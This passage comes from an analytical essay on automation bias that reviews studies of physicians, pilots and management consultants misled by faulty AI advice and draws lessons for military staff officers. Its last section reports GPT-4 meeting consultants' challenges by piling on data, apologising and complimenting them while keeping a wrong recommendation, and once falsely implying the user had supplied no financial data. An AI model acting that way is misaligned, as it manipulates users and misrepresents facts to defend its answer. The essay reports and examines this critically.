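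This deals with the difference in tasks but not with the floor effect. A physician who ignores the AI and is right on 11.5% of images has about a 78% chance of being wrong on both of the images where the AI is wrong, and could then be counted as deferential. For a student who ignores the AI and is right on 8% of images, the chance is about 85%. That difference in skill would produce almost all of the 6.7-point gap, even if the two groups deferred equally readily.

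The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate without AI, by about 19 points among physicians. Part of this difference comes from how deference was defined, because anyone who can get the hard images right unaided is less likely to meet the definition. The weakest diagnosticians may well also rely on AI the most.

Deference also did not fall steadily with experience. In the preprint's analysis of physicians and students together, people with 10 to 20 years of medical experience were less often deferential than those with one to three years, by about 16 points. But those with five to ten years differed little from the one-to-three-year group, as did those with more than 20, although few participants had practised that long. The middle group of mammogram readers had likewise done barely better than the beginners. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed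 Patient*, which reports the study's publication in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, describes a tidier pattern, in which resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience".

Knowledge of skin disease was more clearly associated with deference. Participants who knew more about it deferred less often, by 7.3 points, after adjusting for years of experience and for whether they were physicians or students. Deference was also 4.4 points lower for each extra point on a test of short reasoning puzzles. These figures have the same weakness as the comparison with students, since knowledgeable people would get more images right anyway. They are limited evidence that task expertise matters more than years of experience.

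### Seeing the AI's answer first

The timing of the advice may have mattered more than whether participants were physicians. When participants saw the AI's answer before making their own judgement, the proportion who were deferential rose in most conditions. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, in the group given written explanations. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant after adjustment.

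This comparison uses the same flawed measure of deference, but the flaw matters less here. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the AI first or second, so the two groups should have been about equally skilled. That makes it easier to attribute a difference between them to the order than to attribute a difference between physicians and students to experience.

The study's weakness is its small sample. The 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so an increase of 19 points amounts to three or four people. Average accuracy in the second round was also about the same whether or not participants saw the AI first, for both physicians and lay people. Xu and colleagues state in their abstract that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong, which is plausible but not firmly established.

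In the second round of the AI-first condition, the researchers hid the AI's advice and asked participants to reconsider. If people could set the advice aside, seeing it first should no longer have made a difference. The higher share of deferential participants suggests that some could not, perhaps because the explanation had already changed how they saw the image. Someone who has read that a mole has an irregular border will probably look for the irregularity and may find it.

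This finding matters for staffs because officers using a drafting tool normally see the machine's draft before forming their own judgement. Zewe reports the suggestion that users should commit to a diagnosis before the AI offers alternatives. Similarly, an officer could write down the few most important figures, such as when the enemy reserve could arrive, before opening the draft. That would take much less time than writing the whole estimate, but it would protect only the judgements the officer made in advance.

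### Errors planted in a chatbot's diagnoses

The trial by Qazi and colleagues was closer to how people use chatbots. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and conventional medical resources. Half received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

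Three physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The researchers also recorded whether each participant's first choice of diagnosis was right.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
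| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the difference on the faulty cases because they include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians given faulty advice were right on about 62% of the other three, compared with about 90% for those given only sound advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The 62% therefore includes physicians who never looked at the faulty advice, and those who read it may have done worse.

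Even so, many physicians got the faulty cases right, so they did not always copy the chatbot's recommendations, and some may have noticed the errors. The trial had 22 people in each group, too few to tell whether more experienced physicians did better on these cases.

The larger problem is that nobody measured how either group would have done without ChatGPT. Physicians with wrong advice did worse than physicians with right advice, but the published results don't show how much of the gap came from harm and how much from help. If physicians would have been right on 62% of those three cases on their own, the wrong advice did no harm on average, and the whole gap came from the help the other group received. If they would have been right on 80%, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 18 points and right advice raised it by about ten.

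Qazi and colleagues conclude that wrong recommendations degrade physicians' performance. Their trial supports this if the comparison is with a chatbot that makes no mistakes. That comparison is reasonable for a hospital choosing between products that differ in reliability.

### A baseline from hospital clinicians

An older study includes the missing baseline, though it tested a diagnostic model rather than a chatbot. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes how 572 clinicians in 13 American states assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. They used each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray to judge whether the cause was likely to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Everyone first assessed two cases without AI.

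According to McKnight's Senior Living, the clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. A standard model raised it by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points when its predictions came with explanations. A model that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Explanations reduced that loss to 9.1 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

This is stronger evidence of harm than either of the language-model studies provides. The clinicians were usually right on their own, so their accuracy had plenty of room to fall. They were less accurate with the biased model than with no model, and this drop was considerably larger than the gain from the standard model. The explanations helped little if at all, although they might have been expected to show clinicians that something was wrong with the biased model.

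The clinicians lost about 15% of their original accuracy, compared with about 30% for Xu's lay people when they received wrong advice with a written explanation. This doesn't show that clinicians are half as vulnerable, because the tasks were different and the biased model may not have been wrong in every case. The comparison does suggest that professionals with high baseline accuracy can be misled, and that the near-zero loss among Xu's physicians is not typical of physicians.

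### The limits of AI literacy

All 44 physicians in the ChatGPT trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate a model's output critically. Even so, those who received faulty advice did much worse than those who received good advice.

Every physician in the trial took the course, so the trial cannot show that it was useless. Untrained physicians might have done worse. It does show that 20 hours of AI training is not enough to protect physicians from a chatbot's wrong advice. A physician can know that language models make mistakes and still not recognize which of six diagnoses is wrong.

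The same team then tried giving physicians a warning about each case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians trained in AI into two groups. Both groups could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families.

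Qazi and colleagues found that the group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The physicians received the warnings together, so it is unclear whether the general accuracy figure helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because it showed them where to look.

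Comparing 7.6 points with the 14 points in the first trial doesn't show that the warnings removed half the harm, because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different groups of physicians. The second trial also had no group that received only error-free advice, so it could not measure how much harm remained. Nor do overall scores show whether the physicians became better at telling right advice from wrong or just more suspicious, although indiscriminate suspicion would probably have lowered their scores on the three cases with sound advice.

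A traffic light also depends on other models detecting the error. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's recommendations themselves, and an unaltered model may detect a planted error fairly easily. Errors that language models make on their own could be harder to detect, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistake. The light would then be green, giving the physician a second reason to believe a wrong answer. A headquarters that used one model to check another's estimates would face the same risk.

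*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that physicians will learn a system's faults by using it and seeing what happens to their patients. Physicians in the study saw an AI's classifications of patients and evidence about how well a treatment worked. In the first experiment the treatment was moderately and equally effective for both groups of patients, and in the second it was ineffective for both. In both experiments, the physicians trusted the AI's wrong classifications and did not use the evidence to override them. In the second, they also did not realise that the treatment was useless.

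Feedback on individual answers may still help, since being told that the AI was wrong is easier than working it out from a series of outcomes. But officers get less evidence than these physicians had. A staff seldom learns what would have happened under the plan it rejected, and a bad estimate may do no visible harm if the enemy does something else.

### Editing a message instead of judging a diagnosis

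Most of these physicians had to produce or approve a diagnosis, whereas an officer with a machine-written draft has to read a whole document and correct its errors. The closest medical equivalent is a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which physicians edited AI-drafted replies to patients.

PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with a draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed the errors before the replies were "sent".

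The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. If that range applies to each of the four faulty drafts, the overall failure rate was between 65% and 75%. Physicians sent some replies unedited. A reply also counts as a failure if the physician edited the draft but left the error in place, though it would look carefully reviewed to anyone who checked only whether a human had edited the text.

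These were practising physicians handling a familiar kind of message, so a lack of professional knowledge probably does not explain all the misses. Being a physician was often not enough to catch the errors, but the simulation had no group of novices, so it cannot show whether medical students would have missed more. The sample was also small, and four errors are too few to show which kinds physicians tend to catch.

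The physicians also had good reason to want the drafts to be usable. Medical Economics notes that primary care physicians face growing numbers of messages and have welcomed AI as a way to save time. A physician who checks every statement in a draft as thoroughly as they would research their own reply loses much of that time saving.

### Why the results differ

Baseline skill probably explains much of the conflict. Xu's physicians started with such low accuracy that wrong advice could barely reduce it, while the hospital clinicians started higher and lost a lot. Low skill can also make people depend more on advice, so this floor effect may mean that the most vulnerable people show the least measured harm. An officer who rarely plans river crossings might show no measurable loss from a bad crossing estimate because their own estimate would also have been bad, but the plan would still fail.

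The comparison groups explain another part of the difference between the two results. Xu and colleagues compared physicians' answers with and without AI, whereas Qazi and colleagues compared bad advice with good. Correct advice helped Xu's physicians a great deal, so comparing bad advice with good would have shown a large drop in their performance. Both results could therefore be correct, even for the same physicians.

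When physicians saw the AI's output may also contribute to the difference, but the evidence for this is less clear. Some of Xu's physicians had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Those in the ChatGPT trial could consult the chatbot when they chose, and the physicians who edited messages started from a finished draft. If making an independent judgement first helps people resist wrong advice, the physicians editing drafts had the least protection. They also missed most of the errors, but the studies differed in so many other ways that this may be a coincidence.

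The same physician may also find an error harder to catch in a drafted reply to a patient than in a diagnosis. A diagnosis is a single claim, so a physician who doubts it knows what to check. A reply contains many claims, most of them correct, and editing it draws attention to tone and wording as well as facts. A physician can improve several sentences and feel finished while the one dangerous sentence remains. None of these studies tested this directly by giving physicians the same error once as a bare diagnosis and once inside a longer draft.

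## Airline pilots and faulty automated warnings and flight plans

Airline pilots should be hard to mislead because they train for years and usually have several ways to check what one cockpit system reports. The main experiments on how they handle faulty automation date from the 1990s, and none used a language model. They are still useful here because they tested whether experts look at contrary evidence already in front of them and what happens when a computer proposes a whole plan, which most of the medical studies did not.

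### A false report of an engine fire

In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which electronic displays replace most of the traditional dials. During simulated flights, the automation sometimes failed in ways the pilots could have detected from other instruments. In one event, a message falsely reported an engine fire. A pilot who shut down the engine because of that message made a commission error. Other failures triggered no alert, and a pilot who missed one made an omission error.

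Professional experience did not prevent either kind of error. When explaining their decisions afterwards, some pilots also remembered cues that they would have expected to see but that the simulator had not shown. For example, a pilot who knows the usual signs of an engine fire may sincerely recall seeing them.

Expertise may contribute to this mistake, because someone who has never learned the signs of an engine fire cannot fill them in. The mistake also makes interviews poor evidence of checking. An officer who says "I compared the march time with the map" may believe it and be wrong, so a headquarters needs a record of the checking to know whether its officers check drafts.

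The researchers also told some pilots that they would be held accountable for their performance, which made no significant difference. But pilots who felt accountable, whatever they had been told, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This result came from an analysis after the fact, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. The finding therefore gives little support to the idea that making officers sign for machine-written orders will make them read the orders more closely.

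### Students who had all the knowledge they needed

The same research group gave students a simpler version of the task. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an automated aid that told them when to respond.

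Over 100 events, the aid was right on 88, gave no prompt on six that needed a response, and was wrong on six. Skitka told the students using the aid that it could fail, but that the other instruments were always accurate. A student who saw the aid conflict with the instruments therefore had no reason to believe the aid.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
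|---|---|---|---|
| Gave right advice | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Gave wrong advice | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Total | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The 6.0 in the third row follows from Skitka's totals, and she reports the other figures directly or as average numbers of errors. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. (Skitka's discussion gives the first group 65% accuracy on these events, but her average of 2.44 misses in six implies 59%.) Students with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong directives. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

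These errors can't have come from a lack of knowledge. Anyone who had sat through the instructions knew what a red zone meant, and the gauge was on the same screen as the false directive. Students who followed the directive either didn't look at the gauge or looked and believed the aid anyway. If officers go wrong in the same way, expertise can help only when it changes what they look at or which source they believe.

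The aid still improved the total score. It increased correct responses by about 0.13 for each event on which it was right and reduced them by about 0.52 for each event on which it was silent or wrong. On those figures, an aid that was right more than about 80% of the time would raise the total score, provided students relied on it equally at every level of accuracy. This calculation is rough because Skitka counted any response as success on the six silent events but required the correct response on the 88 ordinary ones. The calculation also gives every event the same weight, whereas a staff might accept 50 small formatting mistakes to avoid one wrong river-crossing site.

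On average, the students underestimated the aid, judging it about 82% reliable when it was about 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct directives. They still relied on it heavily. Similarly, the radiologists who rated supposed AI advice lower used it no differently.

Students who thought the aid gave more bad directives made fewer errors, with correlations of −0.35 for omission errors and −0.44 for commission errors. Suspicion might have made them check, or they might equally have become suspicious because they checked and found more bad directives. Students who felt the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors, and this link was stronger, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors.

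### A second person and a word of warning

Most headquarters would not rely on one reader. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student acted as pilot and the other as co-pilot, and both were responsible for watching the instruments. Every student had the automated aid.

Pairs of students did not differ significantly from students working alone. On average, students missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to flag and followed 3.25 of its six wrong directives. The co-pilots also had up to 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. A co-pilot without this extra work might have caught more errors, but second readers in a headquarters usually have other work too, and each reader may check less because the other is also responsible.

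Unlike students, pilots train to check each other. According to Skitka, a parallel experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center found that automation bias was still a problem in crews of two professional pilots. The experiment did not test pilots working alone, so it could not show how much the second pilot helped.

Comparing the pilots' error rates with the students' would not show whether professionals are less susceptible. The pilots flew realistic scenarios with many systems to watch, while the students had four gauges, a map and a joystick, so a difference in error rates could reflect the difficulty of the task or the students' lack of experience. The two lines of research show that people with and without flying experience make the same types of mistake, but they do not measure how much experience helps prevent them.

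Skitka's second experiment also compared three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and another learned that they must check them. A third group also learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong directives followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 |
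| Must check | 3.31 |
| Must check, with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 |

The explanation reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the usual training, but the students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong directives. Neither the explanation nor the instruction that students must check had a significant effect on omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive had no significant effect on either type of error. The experiment had only four crews or individuals for each combination of conditions and order of trials, so small benefits could have gone undetected.

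The difference between the two types of error makes sense, because a warning can remind people to check the directives they receive, but they have nothing to check when a directive is missing. Similarly, knowing that language models invent unit names does little to help an officer notice that a draft has left out a battalion.

### A computer that proposes the route

Flight planning is much closer to judging an estimate than responding to a gauge is, because the planner compares possible routes, weighs safety against time and fuel, and depends on uncertain forecasts. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a computer tool for changing an aircraft's route after take-off. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying and another 1,800 in military aircraft.

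The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the tool. With the first version, pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out details such as fuel and arrival time. With the second, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. With the third, the computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem, without being asked. Pilots could still request other routes or draw their own.

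All 30 pilots worked through the same four problems, each with thunderstorms on the planned route. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the computer's route or, in the second and fourth problems, went to the same side of the storm as that route. The column for pilots who drew their own routes shows how many made the same choice without a suggestion.

| Problem | Computer's suggestion | Drew own route | Could ask | Received a proposal |
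|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | Reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | Better than the alternative | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | Reasonable, with some risk | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In the second problem, the computer helped. Four of the pilots who drew their own routes went south of the storm, where headwinds added about 3% to their fuel use and eight minutes to their flight time. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind map. The computer had already accounted for the winds, so pilots who took its route benefited even if they hadn't checked them.

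The third problem was designed to expose a weakness in the computer tool, which treated the weather forecast as certain. The tool proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could grow and merge. Summer storms in Texas are known for changing quickly, and a western route was safer. Four of the ten pilots who automatically received the eastern route accepted it, as did three of those who could ask the tool for a route. One of the pilots who drew their own routes without suggestions from the tool also chose it.

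Layton and colleagues conclude that a tool's design can "induce 40% of the pilots studied to select a poor flight plan". This overstates the effect, because one pilot in ten chose the same plan without a suggestion. The difference is three pilots. A standard exact test gives about a 30% chance of a gap at least that large, in either direction, if the automatic proposal had no effect. A harmful effect is plausible, but the experiment was too small to measure it.

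The pilots who received automatic proposals could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They followed the computer's advice 19 times out of 20 in the first two problems, where it was sound, and four times out of ten in the third, where it was faulty. But a headquarters would be unlikely to accept four in ten experienced planners approving a plan with a fault of that kind.

### What the proposal kept out of view

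The first problem gives better evidence of how an early proposal affects experts, even though the computer's route was acceptable. Six of the ten pilots who drew their own routes examined more than one route in detail, compared with one in ten in each of the other groups. Six of the ten also chose a path that stayed further north of the storm than the computer's. Both differences were statistically significant.

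Layton and colleagues asked the pilots to think aloud, and the pilots' comments help explain the difference. Pilots who drew their own route chose it one leg at a time. At one point, they could either turn towards the destination, close to the storm, or continue further away from it. To choose, they enlarged the map and saw how narrow the gap was, which prompted some to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots who started with a finished route mostly looked at it on the national map, where it seemed clear of the storm, and then checked the fuel and arrival time.

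The pilots knew that storms move, but they never reached the point in the task where they would have used that knowledge. Layton and colleagues reject excessive trust in the computer as a shallow explanation. An officer who plans a road march by hand has to work out when each unit crosses the bridge, and may notice that two units would arrive together, but one who reads a finished march table can approve it without working out the crossing times.

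The researchers made the same mistake in the first problem, where they looked at the computer's route without considering how the storm might move. They had predicted that pilots given an automatic proposal would think less about uncertain forecasts, but they had not expected this to happen in that problem.

Looking at alternatives did not solve the problem either. In the San Antonio case, nine of the ten pilots with automatic proposals worked out routes on both sides of the storm, a higher number than in either of the other groups. Several of them then rejected the western route because the forecast showed moderate turbulence on its last third, and returned to the eastern route without considering whether its storms might spread. They treated the computer's plan as the default and judged the alternative more strictly.

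One of these pilots chose the eastern route but said in the interview afterwards that he would prefer the western one. The pilot who had drawn the eastern route himself said the same. Both could apparently tell which route was better, but had not applied that judgement when they chose. This failure differs from that of a physician who cannot identify a rash, and more training in weather might do little to prevent it.

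Pilots who plan a route themselves may still choose a poor one. The pilot who drew the eastern route picked each next point for being furthest from the nearest storm, and never compared the whole route with the western one. Another flew all the way round the eastern side of the weather and used 24% more fuel than the western route would have needed. The researchers therefore suggest that a computer should offer the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot compare them. They add that people may then fix on the routes offered and miss a better one. The same could happen to officers who compare machine-made courses of action.

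A companion study, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Dispatchers plan and follow flights from the ground, so their work resembles a staff officer's more closely than a pilot's does. The study examined both when suggestions helped the dispatchers and when they did harm. Staffs need to consider both, because the feature that misled some pilots over Texas had helped others avoid the headwinds in the second problem.

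Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between performance and the amount or type of flying experience. This is weak evidence that experience makes no difference, because groups of ten pilots could reveal only a very strong relationship and the study included no beginners for comparison. It does show that pilots with thousands of flying hours could still be misled by a poor proposal.

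### Why reliable systems get less attention

The computer in the flight-planning study gave sound advice on the first two problems and poor advice on the third. Every pilot took the problems in the same order, so the experiment can't show whether the early good advice made the pilots less careful. Other researchers have studied that question directly. They usually call the effect complacency, meaning that people monitor an automated system less closely than they should.

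Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this research and explained complacency mainly in terms of attention. It appears when monitoring a machine competes with tasks people must do by hand. People shift their attention to the manual tasks because those visibly suffer if neglected, while the automated task usually goes well even when nobody watches it. They can do this without being lazy or believing the machine is perfect.

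The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. This is likely because checking a reliable system almost always turns out to be unnecessary, so practice teaches people not to check. A pilot with ten years on the same aircraft has had more of this practice than a new pilot, so experience with a tool could increase complacency even while experience with flying improves judgement. This would also explain why Lyell and Coiera found more errors when help was consistently accurate.

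In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues let people get used to a diagnostic aid that worked perfectly in a simulated process-control task. At its first failure, the aid either gave wrong advice or stopped giving any. Wrong advice reduced the accuracy of people's diagnoses much more than missing advice did. People who lost the aid at least knew that they had to do the work themselves. A language model that lacks the information it needs will often produce a complete paragraph anyway, which leaves the officer with wrong advice instead of none.

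### When errors become rare

Some loss of vigilance is reasonable. If checking a figure takes five minutes and missing an error would cause three hours of extra work, checking saves time on average only when the figure has more than about a 3% chance of being wrong. An officer whose tool gets one figure in a hundred wrong would be right to skip the check if extra work were the only risk. But if the error could send a company onto a bridge that cannot carry it, checking is worthwhile even when the tool errs only once in many thousands of figures. The danger is that officers who get used to not checking low-stakes figures will stop checking high-stakes ones too.

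A more accurate model may not reduce the number of errors that get through, because officers may check its advice less carefully. Suppose, to take invented figures, that an older tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 estimates and officers catch 70% of them, so 30 get through. A newer tool makes only 50 errors, but officers have relaxed and catch 30% of them, so 35 get through. If the newer tool made only 20 errors, it would be an improvement even if officers caught none. The result depends on whether the drop in errors outweighs the drop in vigilance, and the experiments on pilots don't measure that for language models.

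In the last case, the officers would be useless as a safeguard, although the overall results had improved. That matters if the 20 remaining errors are unusually serious, or if conditions change and the tool starts making more. A model that performs well in a familiar exercise might do much worse on unfamiliar ground against an enemy trying to deceive it. The officers would then need a skill they previously had little reason to maintain.

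Even after years of using a very good tool, they would also have had few chances to learn what its errors look like. An officer who reads five estimates a week for two years reads about 520. If one estimate in 50 is wrong, about ten of those will be wrong, and an officer who catches 30% of the errors will notice about three.

Training can supply some of that experience. In the laboratory research that Parasuraman and Manzey draw on, people who experienced an aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had only been told it could fail. This reduced their complacency but did not eliminate it. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude more broadly that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is consistent with the results for Skitka's students, who improved somewhat after hearing about the problem but still followed many wrong directives.

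A staff could try something similar by planting errors in practice drafts and telling officers afterwards which ones they missed. The errors would have to be chosen carefully, because officers who practise on misspelt unit names may get good at finding those but still miss a plausible march time based on the wrong road. The exercise would also need some sound drafts, and it would have to be repeated, because officers would stop checking again after months of good drafts.

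## Consultants and lawyers checking text written by a language model

A staff officer's work is more like a management consultant's or a lawyer's than like diagnosing a rash or choosing a flight path. All three read long documents, weigh different kinds of evidence, and write a recommendation or an argument that someone else will act on. Consultants have been studied in a large randomised experiment. The evidence about lawyers comes mostly from mistakes exposed in court, and it reveals much less about expertise.

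### A business case that GPT-4 got wrong

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which hires about 1% of its applicants. The study first appeared as a working paper in September 2023. The consultants used an April 2023 version of GPT-4, then the most capable model available.

About half of the consultants did creative and writing tasks that GPT-4 handled well. The other 373 received a business case that the researchers and BCG had designed to be hard for GPT-4. They had to tell a fictional chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth, using notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant. GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand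 when given the instructions, the data and the interviews.

In an invented example, the figures show one brand growing fastest, but a manager mentions in an interview that most of its growth came from a single order. Someone who overlooked that remark would probably recommend the wrong brand. A staff estimate could fail in the same way if its movement table is correct but it misses a note in an annex that the bridge is closed.

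All the consultants first solved a similar case without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of how to write good prompts.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
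| Rated coherence (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The group without AI provides the baseline that the ChatGPT trial in Pakistan lacked, and its accuracy was high enough to rule out a floor effect. GPT-4 lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, or by 24.5 points among consultants who also had the training. Those consultants lost roughly 29% of the right answers they would otherwise have given, compared with 16% for those without the training. The 95% intervals are wide, at about 3.5 to 24 points without the training and 14 to 35 points with it, but accuracy clearly fell in both groups. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because performance could affect the consultants' bonuses.

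Most consultants with GPT-4 still recommended the right brand, but this doesn't show that they caught GPT-4's error. They wrote their own prompts, so some may have steered the model to the right answer, and others may have solved the case before using it. The experiment measures the effect of having the tool. If some consultants never received wrong advice, the effect of reading such advice is larger than the one measured.

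It also used only one case, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 did badly on it. The result shows that a hidden fault can mislead many capable people at once, but not how often such faults arise.

Newer models might well solve this case. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect the set of tasks that AI does well to keep changing, and they call its boundary "jagged" because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. Later research suggests that AI can still go wrong on business strategy. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, found that ChatGPT, Claude and other models mostly favoured popular strategies, such as differentiation and long-term thinking, whatever the company's circumstances. They did not study whether consultants would notice the problem. Consultants could find fashionable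 advice particularly hard to doubt, since it resembles what their colleagues already recommend.

### Better writing around a wrong answer

Other BCG consultants and business students rated how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, without knowing which brand was right. Their role was roughly that of a commander whose staff presents its finished work.

The graders gave higher ratings to recommendations written with GPT-4, even when the conclusion was wrong. Wrong recommendations written without AI averaged 5.3 out of 10. After adjustment for differences between the consultants, GPT-4 added about 1.8 points to wrong recommendations, or 1.4 points in the group with training. That puts them at around 7, above the average of just under 6 for right recommendations written without AI. A reader choosing between two recommendations by coherence would often have picked a wrong one written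 with GPT-4 over a right one written without it.

This comparison is less reliable than the one for accuracy. Only about 20 people without AI got the case wrong, and they may have been weaker writers than the people who got it wrong with GPT-4. Still, the scores show that the quality of the writing was a poor guide to whether the recommendation was right, so a commander who relies on muddled prose as a sign of bad advice would have had little warning. The researchers had asked the raters to judge coherence, so the scores don't show that the raters would have approved the wrong recommendation.

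### Skill, tenure and training

Consultants who had been at BCG for more than a year were about 12 percentage points more likely to recommend the right brand than newer ones, and those who had solved the first case correctly were about 11 points more likely than those who had not. Both figures combine consultants who used AI with those who didn't, so they show that skilled consultants did better at the task, but not that GPT-4 misled them less.

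Suppose that experienced consultants were right 90% of the time alone and 70% of the time with GPT-4, while newer ones were right 78% and 58% of the time. The experienced group would be 12 points ahead in both conditions, but both groups would be 20 points less accurate with GPT-4. The average gap could also be 12 points if experience made no difference without AI and a large difference with it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues used tenure and skill only as statistical controls and did not report which pattern their data fit.

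All the participants were also early in their careers, and the researchers warn that senior managers might respond differently. Comparing first-year with third-year consultants is of limited use for predicting how a colonel would perform.

The training is easier to assess because the researchers assigned it at random. It consisted of videos and documents on using GPT-4 effectively, and it did not protect the consultants. Those who received it were about 11 points less accurate than those who had GPT-4 but no training. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but a large protective effect is very unlikely.

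In the creative tasks, the same training slightly increased the benefit of GPT-4. The training therefore seems to have helped people when the model was good at the task and possibly hurt them when it wasn't. This would happen if training made people more willing to accept the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Written explanations had a similar effect on the lay people who judged photographs of moles.

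A course on how the model fails might work better than one on how to prompt it, since learning about automation errors gave Skitka's students some protection. Headquarters that offer "AI training" should say which kind they mean, because learning to get a good draft from a model may not help officers find its mistakes.

The consultants with training also finished fastest, in 26 minutes compared with 38 for those without AI. They may have saved part of that time by reading the interviews less carefully, but the experiment can't confirm this because GPT-4 also sped up the writing.

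### Challenging the model in the chat

*GenAI as a Power Persuader* (Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) examines conversations in which BCG consultants questioned GPT-4's answer. The consultants used the model to choose which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and found that 72 consultants had tried to validate the model's output. Walsh describes the study for MIT Sloan in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

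An abstract of *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the total number of consultants as 244. The two GPT-4 groups in the brand case also total 244, so the conversations almost certainly come from the same experiment. If so, only about 30% of the consultants challenged the model in the chat. Others may have checked its answer against the spreadsheet without mentioning it in the chat, which a log of prompts would not show.

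Skills4Good AI, a training organisation, reports that the consultants tried to validate GPT-4's output 132 times, or just under twice per person. They checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies or disagreed outright. GPT-4 typically responded by arguing harder for its recommendation. According to Walsh, it first added statistics and other supporting information. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, complimented them and assured them of its effort, but kept the same conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of arguments. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and suggested that the user had not provided any financial data.

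Each of these responses could discourage a doubtful reader. An apology looks like a correction even if the conclusion stays the same. Extra data gives the consultant more to check and may make the original objection seem minor. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that large amounts of unrequested analysis could lead users to override their expert judgement.

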